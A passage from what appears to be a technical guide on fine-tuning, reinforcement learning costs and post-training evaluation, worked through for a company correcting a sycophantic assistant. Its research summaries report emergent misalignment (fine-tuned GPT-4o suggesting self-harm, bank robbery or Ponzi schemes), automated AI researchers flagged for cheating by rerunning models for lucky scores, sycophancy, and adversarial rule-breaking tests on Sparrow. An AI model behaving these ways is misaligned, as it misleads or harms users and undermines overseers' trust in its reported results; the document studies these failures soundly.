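However, each weight is updated in only a fraction of the training steps. To fit the assistant on two chips, the company would need to split the weights into at least 56 chunks. With 16 conversations per step, one epoch has 1,250 steps, so each chunk would get about 22 steps. That might leave much of the model undertrained, so the method looks better suited to larger datasets.

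### Do adapters match full fine-tuning?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using datasets that ranged from about 100,000 questions and answers to 20 billion tokens of text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA performed substantially worse than full fine-tuning on the new material but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning changed the weights by amounts whose rank was 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's, so a small adapter could not have reproduced those changes.

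Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reached a more favourable conclusion in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when it had adapters in every layer and a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because training on 20 billion tokens is very different from training on a few thousand examples. O'Neill and colleagues, whose experiments are the most systematic of the three, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in 72 matched settings, with 5,000 examples in each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss every time, but LoRA typically achieved 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement.

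The remaining gap also shrank as models grew, averaging 0.008 for the smallest model and 0.003 for the 32-billion-parameter one. A gap of 0.003 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 0.3 percent in relative terms, for example from 50 percent to 49.85 percent, which users would be unlikely to notice. When graders scored the models' answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

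A poorly chosen learning rate can easily produce a larger difference than this. O'Neill and colleagues first fine-tuned all the weights of the 80-billion-parameter model at a rate 2.6 times higher than their rule recommends. Once they corrected the rate, the two methods came within 0.003 of each other. Liu and colleagues report a much wider gap on RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, where LoRA averaged 68.3 on a set of language tests and full fine-tuning averaged 74.9. Because that model is so old and small, the result is weak evidence about an assistant with 70 billion parameters.

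In the newer experiments, LoRA and full fine-tuning weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions by similar amounts, which counts against the claim that LoRA forgets less. Choosing an adapter therefore does not protect against side effects, at least for short runs on narrow tasks.

Raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the validation loss by 0.006 to 0.010, but doubling it to 128 reduced the loss by less than 0.001 more. The loss at rank 32 was within 0.003 of the loss at rank 64, with half as many weights to train. These tests used one learning rate and models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so larger datasets may well need higher ranks.

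There are reasons to be cautious about all of the Baseten results. The company sells model training and hosting, and it built its training data by having a model revise each answer until the answer passed the same grader that later scored the results. Such clean, consistent data may be easier for an adapter to learn than the mixed examples most developers have.

### Choosing a method for the assistant

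A LoRA adapter is the sensible default when the examples change how a model responds and the answers total no more than several million tokens. Full fine-tuning becomes more attractive when the dataset is much larger or has to teach a new skill. No published threshold separates the two cases. A developer who is unsure can train a smaller model from the same family both ways. In the Baseten experiments, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was wider on small models, so if LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the smaller model, it will probably do so on the large one.

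The company's case clearly suits an adapter. The assistant can already give the right answers and explain them, and its 20,000 final replies would contain perhaps 3 million tokens, within the range of 0.65 to 15 million that O'Neill and colleagues tested. None of their tasks involved resisting pressure from a user, though, so the company still has to test whether an adapter corrects this fault.

The company could begin with the 1,000 conversations that people have already read. Training a rank-32 adapter on them for one epoch would cost about 30 cents. If the assistant starts to hold its ground, the company can train on the full set and try learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, at $6 per run. Renting four H100s for an eight-hour day would cost $94 and leave time for several attempts. Renting the 16 chips for full fine-tuning would cost $378 for the same day.

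The company should set aside a few hundred of the generated conversations to compare these runs and keep the 500 human-written ones for the final test. Validation loss alone would not be enough to choose a run, because a run with slightly lower loss could still produce a more stubborn model.

If the best adapter fails, one run of full fine-tuning is a cheap way to find out whether the adapter was too small. If the fully fine-tuned model makes the same mistakes, the problem is probably the training examples. Most likely, they show the assistant good replies written by another model, but never what is wrong with the replies it would have written.

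## Reinforcement learning and why its cost has grown

Reinforcement learning can correct the assistant's bad replies because it trains the model on text the model has just written. Training this way costs more per token, and leading developers now do far more of it than they did in 2022.

### One training step

A training step starts with rollouts, in which the software takes a conversation where the user has just objected and has the assistant write the next reply, usually 8 or 16 times. In some replies the assistant will keep its position, and in others it will give in.

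A scorer then rates each reply. For the company's sums, an ordinary program could give 1 point if the reply ends on the right number and 0 if it doesn't. What matters for training is the *advantage*, which is how much better a reply did than expected. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the standard method for open models, the expected score is the average for the group:

advantage = score − average score of the group

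If 4 of 16 replies hold firm, the average score is 0.25. Each reply that holds firm then has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

Next, the software compares the model with a *reference model*, a fixed copy from before reinforcement learning began. Both calculate how probable the reply y is after the conversation x, and training maximises

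score − β × log(p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x))

The second term penalises drift from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters to a company that wants to change one behaviour and keep the rest.

Finally, the software adjusts the weights to make replies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. This update uses the same forward and backward pass as supervised fine-tuning.

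| Operation | FLOP per rollout token |
|---|---|
| Generating the reply | 2N |
| Running the reference model | 2N |
| Updating the weights | 6N |
| Total | 10N |

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the update, which takes 6N. A reward model as large as the assistant would add another 2N to reinforcement learning. Some recent methods leave out the reference model, which saves 2N. With an adapter, the update falls to about 4N, and switching the adapter off gives the reference model without a second copy.

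For the 70-billion-parameter assistant, a billion rollout tokens take 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 490 GPU-hours, or $1,450, but generation seldom gets near 40 percent.

### Why generation uses chips poorly

To write one token, the chips must read all 140 gigabytes of the assistant's weights from memory. If they are generating only one reply at a time, they do only two operations with each weight. An H100 can do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one 2-byte weight, so it would run at about 0.3 percent of its rated speed.

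Writing many replies at once is more efficient, because the chips read each weight once for all of them. With about 300 replies, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. But each reply also has its own stored intermediate results, about 2.6 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens in a model with Chinchilla's dimensions. For 300 replies of 1,000 tokens, the chips would have to read 780 gigabytes of these results, as well as the weights, each time they added a token to every reply. That limits utilisation to about 15 percent. Newer model designs store much less per token, although longer replies offset some of the saving.

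Replies also finish at different times, and the longest one in a group holds up the rest. Developers deal with this by generating replies on some chips while training on others, so some replies come from slightly older weights than the ones being trained. Training still works with a small gap but becomes unstable if the gap is too large.

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) measured how well rollout generation and training keep up with each other in four runs that trained large open models to fix software. In every run, the training chips spent much of their time waiting for rollouts.

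| Model | Training chips | Generating chips | Time the training chips waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30 percent |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74 percent |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32 to 48 | 24 | 30 to 60 percent |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second set-up | 32 | 64 | 60 percent |

In the first run, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60 percent of them, mostly to avoid waiting for the slowest. In the GLM-5 run, the tasks were too easy. For an average of 55 percent of the problems, every attempt succeeded, so the computing time used for those rollouts was wasted.

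In the first run, the training chips reached only 10.5 percent utilisation, and there were three generating chips for every training chip. On those figures, a billion tokens of training for the company's assistant would take about 4,500 GPU-hours, or $13,000, nine times the simple estimate. That is probably too pessimistic for short conversations, because Chen and colleagues used long programming tasks and open-source software they were still learning to configure. The company should still expect to pay well over $1,450.

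### Reward models and the case of Sparrow

To score politeness or evasiveness, which a program can't easily judge, the company would need a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small addition that outputs one number, s, for each reply. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

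An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a predicted 73 percent chance of being the rater's choice. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it resembles next-token training with only two possible answers. Training on 20,000 comparisons, with 500 tokens for each version of the conversation, would cost the company about $17 in computing.

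Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used reward models to turn Chinchilla into Sparrow, an assistant that answers questions and can search the web. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to make the model break it.

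The researchers used the choices to train a reward model for preference, and the attacks to train another that estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule. Sparrow's reward combined the two scores, with smaller rewards for valid and concise replies. To get enough conversations, the researchers also had Sparrow play the user. Each new message could start another exchange, up to 12 messages long.

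Memory was a serious obstacle because the training system had to hold five models of Chinchilla's size, including the one in training, the reference model and the reward models. At 2 bytes per weight, five separate copies would fill 700 gigabytes, not counting gradients or running averages. Glaese and colleagues left the bottom 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers unchanged in every model, so all five could share one copy of them. Each model needed its own copy of only the top 16 layers, which reduced the total to about 250 gigabytes.

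Sharing layers can also reduce computation, although training then can't alter the shared four fifths of the model. The reference model needs to run only its own top fifth, and the backward pass stops at layer 65. By the counts used earlier, generation takes 2N, the reference model 0.4N and the update 2.8N, for a total of 5.2N instead of 10N.

Sparrow broke a rule in 8 percent of conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. According to DeepMind's announcement, the prompted Chinchilla broke rules roughly three times as often. Supervised fine-tuning on good conversations also reduced violations compared with prompting, so the improvement wasn't all due to reinforcement learning.

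Sparrow could also write eight replies and show the one with the best combined score. This selection raised the share of replies that raters preferred, whether the model had only been prompted or had been trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with this selection gave the best results on both preference and rule-following.

Selection deserves a separate test, as ratings of answers backed by a search result show. Raters found 68 percent of these answers plausible and supported when the model trained with reinforcement learning chose between two candidates, and 70 percent when the prompted model decided whether to search. The margins of error are about three percentage points, so training had no visible benefit on this measure. The best version reached 78 percent.

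The choice of reward mattered as much as the method. Training on preference alone made people like the replies much more but also increased rule violations. Adding rule scores and hostile conversations to the training reduced violations.

Even then, Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. Search results also made some bad answers look well supported. More computing power would not have fixed either problem.

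### Training on comparisons without rollouts

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, learns from comparisons without generating anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it starts from the same objective as above, a score minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. That objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

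p_ref(y | x) × e^(score ÷ β)

A developer can turn this around and calculate the score from the two probabilities:

score = β × log(p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)) + a constant that depends only on x

A comparison involves two replies to the same conversation, so the constant cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward model's formula. If w is the reply that the rater preferred and l is the other, the loss is

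−log σ(β × [log(p(w | x) ÷ p_ref(w | x)) − log(p(l | x) ÷ p_ref(l | x))])

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Training raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the other one, measured from where the reference model started. The language model in effect acts as its own reward model.

This takes 8N FLOP per token, 6N for the update and 2N for the reference model, and all of it runs efficiently in parallel. Twenty thousand comparisons would take the company about 8 GPU-hours, or $23. Meta chose the method for Llama 3 after finding that it needed less computing than reinforcement learning and produced models that followed instructions better.

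Because the replies are fixed in advance, the model starts to make mistakes as it changes that appear in none of the comparisons, and the training doesn't correct them. The loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so both can become less likely. Meta added an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred reply to prevent this.

DPO is an obvious method for the company to try before full reinforcement learning. The rejected replies should come from its own assistant, because those replies contain the apologies the training is meant to remove.

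### When a separate critic pays for itself

GRPO estimates the expected score by averaging the scores of a group of replies. The older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second model, called a *critic*, to predict the score from the text so far. The critic can evaluate individual steps of a long rollout, whereas a group average gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. But a critic as large as the assistant would need another 1,120 gigabytes of memory and at least 6N more FLOP per token.

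*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. Which method did better depended mostly on the batch size, the number of rollouts behind each update. The critic reduces random noise in the advantages, but so does averaging over more rollouts. With a large enough batch, there is little noise left for the critic to remove, but its prediction errors remain.

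PPO generally outperformed GRPO with small batches. On mathematics problems answered in a single reply, at 1,024 rollouts per batch, GRPO overtook the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic and matched the others. On longer tasks, where a model operates a computer through typed commands, PPO led at 128 rollouts per batch, but GRPO matched it by 2,048.

The number of steps in a task had a much bigger effect in simple simulations of physical control. GRPO beat a heavily used critic at a batch size of 4 when each attempt had 5 actions, but needed a batch size of 65,536 to do so when each attempt had 200.

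Wei and colleagues conclude that training a critic is worthwhile when the computing budget is small, because it saves more computation in rollouts than the training uses. With a large budget, GRPO can get the same result with less computation. Their language models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they ran each of the computer tasks once per setting, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The company's conversations are short and take little computation to repeat, which favours GRPO with a large batch.

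### From a small final step to the largest workload

OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to pretrain GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6 percent of the pretraining figure.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published comparable numbers for two later models. Its V3 model took 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain and 5,000 to post-train. DeepSeek put V3's total training cost, including a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, at $5.6 million. R1, a reasoning model built from the same base, took a further 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

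| Model | Training after pretraining, as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning only | 1.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 percent |

About two thirds of R1's extra time went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no example answers. Lambert (2026) explains in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that R1-Zero's reasoning gave R1 a starting point. R1 then went through supervised training, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more supervised training on selected answers and a final round of reinforcement learning. None of the figures includes the failed experiments.

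As late as June 2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. One obstacle was that nobody could predict what a larger run would achieve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to fix this by fitting a curve to the share of test problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

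R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share and C is the compute spent. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how quickly it improves around that point. Suppose R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The model would reach 40 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56 percent after 100,000. Another 900,000 GPU-hours would add only about three points.

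The study's experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about as many as retraining the company's assistant from scratch would take. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They usually started fitting the curve only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a very short trial may be of little use for estimating the ceiling.

They also developed a training recipe, ScaleRL, and found that it worked better on a larger model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model, using one sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

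Later work is more cautious about forecasting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this curve and a simpler straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit the existing data almost perfectly. On mathematics problems, their forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute already spent, but they are less reliable for coding and planning. Most runs stop long before performance levels off, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to double a run, but not whether to make it a hundred times longer.

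Spending has risen sharply all the same. Lambert's talk includes a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing.

| Workload | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67 percent | 7 percent |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| Everything else, including answers to users | 28 percent | 38 percent |

The estimate covers all of the two companies' computing, and its figures for the later quarters are projections. The ratios for InstructGPT and R1, by contrast, compare stages in the making of one model. A company's total also includes trial runs and models it never releases, so the 55 percent does not measure the cost of post-training a single model.

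A falling share also doesn't have to mean less pretraining. If the companies' total computing grew more than about tenfold over the period, pretraining grew too. The estimate does suggest a reversal in priorities, with post-training going from about a fourteenth of the pretraining workload to nearly eight times as much.

### Why each run takes more computing

Tasks have become much longer. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million rollouts from one day of a production run.

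| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

He thinks the longest of these probably run to millions of tokens each. By the 10N rule, 16 attempts at one task, each a million tokens long, would take about 8 GPU-hours for a model the size of the company's assistant, compared with about 14 seconds on one GPU for 16 conversations of 500 tokens. The real figure for the long attempts would be far higher, because at that length comparing tokens with one another takes much more computation than the calculations with the weights.

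Scoring also takes more compute than it used to. Many newer tasks have no automatic test, so a language model has to read and mark each attempt. If that model is as large as the one being trained, it adds at least 2N operations per token, and more if it reasons before giving a score.

Developers also use other models to check the written reasoning of the model in training for signs of cheating or other misconduct. OpenAI put the overhead of this monitoring at about 20 percent of the computing used to generate the monitored text.

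Developers have also started to train several models in order to make one. In this approach, which Lambert traces to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, each copy of a fine-tuned model becomes a specialist in one field through its own reinforcement learning. The developer then combines the specialists in a single model by *on-policy distillation*. The combined model, called the student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that field calculates how probable it finds each token. Training lowers the average of

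log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

This makes the student avoid tokens to which the specialist assigns low probability. The specialist gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole rollout, so the student can learn from far fewer rollouts. Each token takes about as much compute as in reinforcement learning: 2N to generate, 2N for the teacher and 6N to update. Most of the extra compute goes into training the specialists, because ten specialists require ten reinforcement learning runs before the final model exists. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use the same approach.

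Trial and error also adds to the cost. In its analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI argues that post-training is hard to expand quickly because developers have to run many experiments, which cost more on large models, and need a lot of good data, which takes time to design.

### Spending on abilities and spending on conduct

Most of these causes have to do with making models more capable. Software engineering and web research need long rollouts, and the specialists are used mostly to raise performance in particular fields. A company that wants its assistant to stop agreeing with mistakes needs neither long rollouts nor specialists. Its tasks resemble the instruction-following tasks whose rollouts took Microsoft AI two minutes.

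The published totals don't separate spending on a model's abilities from spending on its conduct. SemiAnalysis puts all post-training and reinforcement learning in one category, and DeepSeek's figures for R1 combine reasoning and conduct. A clean division may not be possible, because the same rollouts can teach a model to repair software and to report honestly when the repair has failed.

InstructGPT and Sparrow are better guides to the cost of changing a model's conduct, since both projects mainly dealt with how an existing model behaves towards users. However, they are four years old. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists character training among the questions that published research has badly neglected, so there is little newer evidence.

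The company can at least estimate its own costs for the assistant. One pass of reinforcement learning over its 20,000 conversations, with 16 replies to each, would process about 160 million tokens.

| Method | Tokens | FLOP per token | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 10 million | 6N | $9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 20 million | 8N | $23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 160 million | 10N | $230 at 40 percent utilisation, $2,100 at the efficiency of the first SemiAnalysis run |

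Even the highest figure is less than the company would pay one engineer to work two days a week for a month. Setting up the software could easily take that long, since generation, scoring and training have to work together. The scorer must also reward the assistant for giving way when the user is right.

### How pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can do

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between a better base model and reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with chess, because repeating both stages many times with a large language model would cost too much.

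They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, the models practised on puzzles and earned a point only if every move was right. The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fitted the results with a straight line:

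R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first try, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R_ref is the value of R at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in C raises R by the same amount, B.

More pretraining gave a model a better start and made it improve faster. A model that was better at predicting human moves before reinforcement learning had a higher R_ref, and the slope, B, grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

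As the compute budget grew, the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning shifted towards reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share rose from 5 to 32 percent. With little compute, it was best to improve the base model. Once the base model was good enough, additional reinforcement learning helped more than additional pretraining.

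How much reinforcement learning helps depends on what the developer wants. It raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, which extra pretraining often improved more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to choose good moves that they already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

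Chess is much simpler than conversation. Shen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and every puzzle had one right answer that a program could check. Longer pretraining also gave a higher score and a steeper slope in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they pretrained on mathematical text. This supports the chess result, but the model was a seventieth of the size of the company's assistant, and mathematics also has answers that a program can check. Applying the 32 percent to a large model would be a mistake, as would assuming that politeness under pressure follows the same trend.

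The need for a good start probably does carry over, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every reply gives in. An assistant that almost never holds firm will seldom produce a good reply to learn from, which is also a problem when choosing the best of 16 answers. The company should therefore train the $6 adapter first and begin reinforcement learning only if the assistant then holds firm sometimes but not reliably.

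## Checking the changed model and repairing side effects

Training the company's adapter costs about $6, but a thorough check can cost hundreds of times as much. A low training loss doesn't show whether the assistant will keep its position when a real user disagrees, or whether it has become ruder or worse at programming.

### The order of the checks

The company should first run every check on the assistant as it was before training, because without those results it can't tell a side effect from a weakness that was already there. It can then test the new version in the order below and stop as soon as a check fails.

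| Check | What to test | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour on unseen cases | The 500 human-written conversations | The assistant still gives in, or now rejects true corrections too |
| Same behaviour in unlike situations | Long conversations, upset users, medical and legal facts, errors in code | It holds firm on sums but gives in elsewhere |
| Abilities that should stay the same | Mathematics, general knowledge, programming, following instructions | Scores fall, or answers change in length or format |
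| New faults | Harmful requests, hostile prompts, long tasks | Conduct unrelated to the training gets worse |

The last check is the easiest to leave incomplete, because the developer has to look for faults it did not expect. According to OpenAI, the test results for the sycophantic GPT-4o update generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

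Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar series of checks on ten faults, including sycophancy. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train small open models and tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip. For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not on one more. The researchers also tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and used Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult situations over several turns to provoke bad behaviour.

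They scored each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every one of them to score above zero overall. For all ten faults, the top method also improved on the hidden benchmark. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked with only one visible benchmark, so the company has good reason to test several kinds of disagreement.

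Sycophancy was hard to remove. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the full system closed only 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another. Chen and colleagues also had some agents look for more unusual methods. For sycophancy, the method these agents found did at least as well on the visible benchmarks but worse in the Petri audits, so good benchmark results can't replace the audits.

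### Small losses and lucky scores

In the same experiments, a method failed the ability check only if the new model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the old model's. This rule can miss large losses when the test is small. Suppose the old model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80 percent, and the new model answers 370, or 74 percent. Their intervals are roughly 76.5 to 83.5 percent and 70 to 78 percent, which overlap, so the new model passes.

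Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive. The new version might get 60 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, the company would expect about 45 of these 90 changes to go each way, give or take nine. Sixty new errors are well outside that range, so the drop is probably real. Using 10,000 questions would also help, because the intervals would then no longer overlap after a drop of about 1.6 points.

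Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, because a model that is no better can look better by luck. Suppose the company trains 20 equally good adapters that each fail 10 percent of the time. If each is tested on 250 conversations, the lowest measured failure rate would typically be about 6.5 percent.

In the Claude experiment, a monitor flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved running the same model again in the hope of a better score. For this reason, the company should use the 500 human-written conversations only to test the adapter it has already chosen. If it uses the failures from a test to write new training data, it also needs new test conversations.

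### Why checking can cost more than training

The full evaluation of Gopher took 4.72 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1 percent of its pretraining compute but about 90 times as much as the 60-step run that produced GopherCite. At the H100 price and utilisation assumed for the company, the evaluation would cost $9,800 and the training run $110.

Processing a test token takes a third as much computing as training on one. For full fine-tuning on the company's 10 million tokens, testing therefore takes more computing than training once the test exceeds 30 million tokens. A small change doesn't make the test shorter. Gopher's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, so even a very broad evaluation looked small by comparison.

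BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, took 71 percent of Gopher's evaluation compute, and a test for toxic continuations took another 13 percent. A developer could save a lot of compute by running such tests only on versions that have passed the ones that use less.

Much of the work was also avoidable. Rae and colleagues explain that their software repeatedly processed text shared by several test items. For example, Gopher answered multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option after the question. If the question and its worked examples take 1,000 tokens and there are four short options, starting again for each option means processing about 4,000 tokens. Prompt caching reduces this to little more than 1,000.

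Removing such repetition would have cut the computation needed by a factor of 4 to 100, depending on the test. If those factors applied to the whole evaluation, it would cost between about $100 and $2,400.

Long agent tasks are expensive to test for a different reason. The model may make hundreds of tool calls and write a great deal of text before the test produces a single result. Erdil and colleagues assumed in 2025 that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at a retail price of $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. At that price, one attempt at each of 200 tasks would cost $1,500, and four attempts at each would cost $6,000. Attempts also take time. The typical software-engineering attempt in Microsoft AI's 2026 figures took 93 minutes.

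### Lost skills and replay

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the loss on the new examples doesn't penalize worse performance on those tasks. The resulting decline in earlier skills is called *forgetting*. For example, BLOOMZ did worse on programming problems after fine-tuning, though this was partly due to its habit of writing short answers.

The usual remedy is *replay*, in which the developer mixes examples of older behaviour into the new training data. The model then minimises

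loss on new examples + λ × loss on old examples

where λ sets how much the old examples count. A high value protects earlier skills but can slow down the change that the developer wants.

Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by adding training updates on GPT-3's pretraining text, and raters didn't like the answers any less. This worked better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, but some losses remained. Training can also make a model's conduct worse. Sparrow broke more rules after it was trained on raters' preferences alone.

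The company can replay examples from the assistant's earlier post-training if it still has them. Otherwise, it can collect ordinary requests, have the unchanged assistant answer them, and keep only the good replies. Adding ten million tokens of these examples would double the length of the adapter run and raise its cost from $6 to $12. The examples should include programming, long explanations and anything else the company wants to preserve.

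### When a narrow bad habit spreads

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the models also suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour beyond the trained task *emergent misalignment*.

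The effect did not appear with secure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it also did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it apparently mattered that the model was giving it to people who had not asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

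A copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and are also harder for a person checking the data to spot. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

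The researchers traced much of the change to a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call the toxic persona. Steering GPT-4o along this direction produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned copies the opposite way reduced such answers. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also takes on their other behaviour.

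The share of bad examples matters, but no single limit is safe in every case. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75 percent for code. The toxic persona was already more active at 5 percent, when the ordinary test still detected no misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that the choice of examples matters too. Training on one selected 5 percent of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of 20 percent, while another selection produced up to 60 percent.

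This makes a programming error more dangerous for the company. Its 20,000 conversations contain about 40,000 assistant turns, of which 10,000 are wrong first answers that the training is supposed to ignore. If the software applied the penalty to every turn, a quarter of the answers the model trained on would be wrong. The same share caused trouble with health advice, although wrong sums that are then corrected may well be less harmful. Before training, the company should print a few examples and check which tokens carry a penalty.

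A developer with access to the activations could also measure known warning signs such as the toxic persona. As a further reason for internal checks, Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so checks that read only their text may catch fewer problems.

### How easily the damage reverses

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps and about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5 percent.

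The repair was less complete than it appears from those scores. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from an unrelated field can evidently suppress the spread of misbehaviour while leaving more of the original habit in place.

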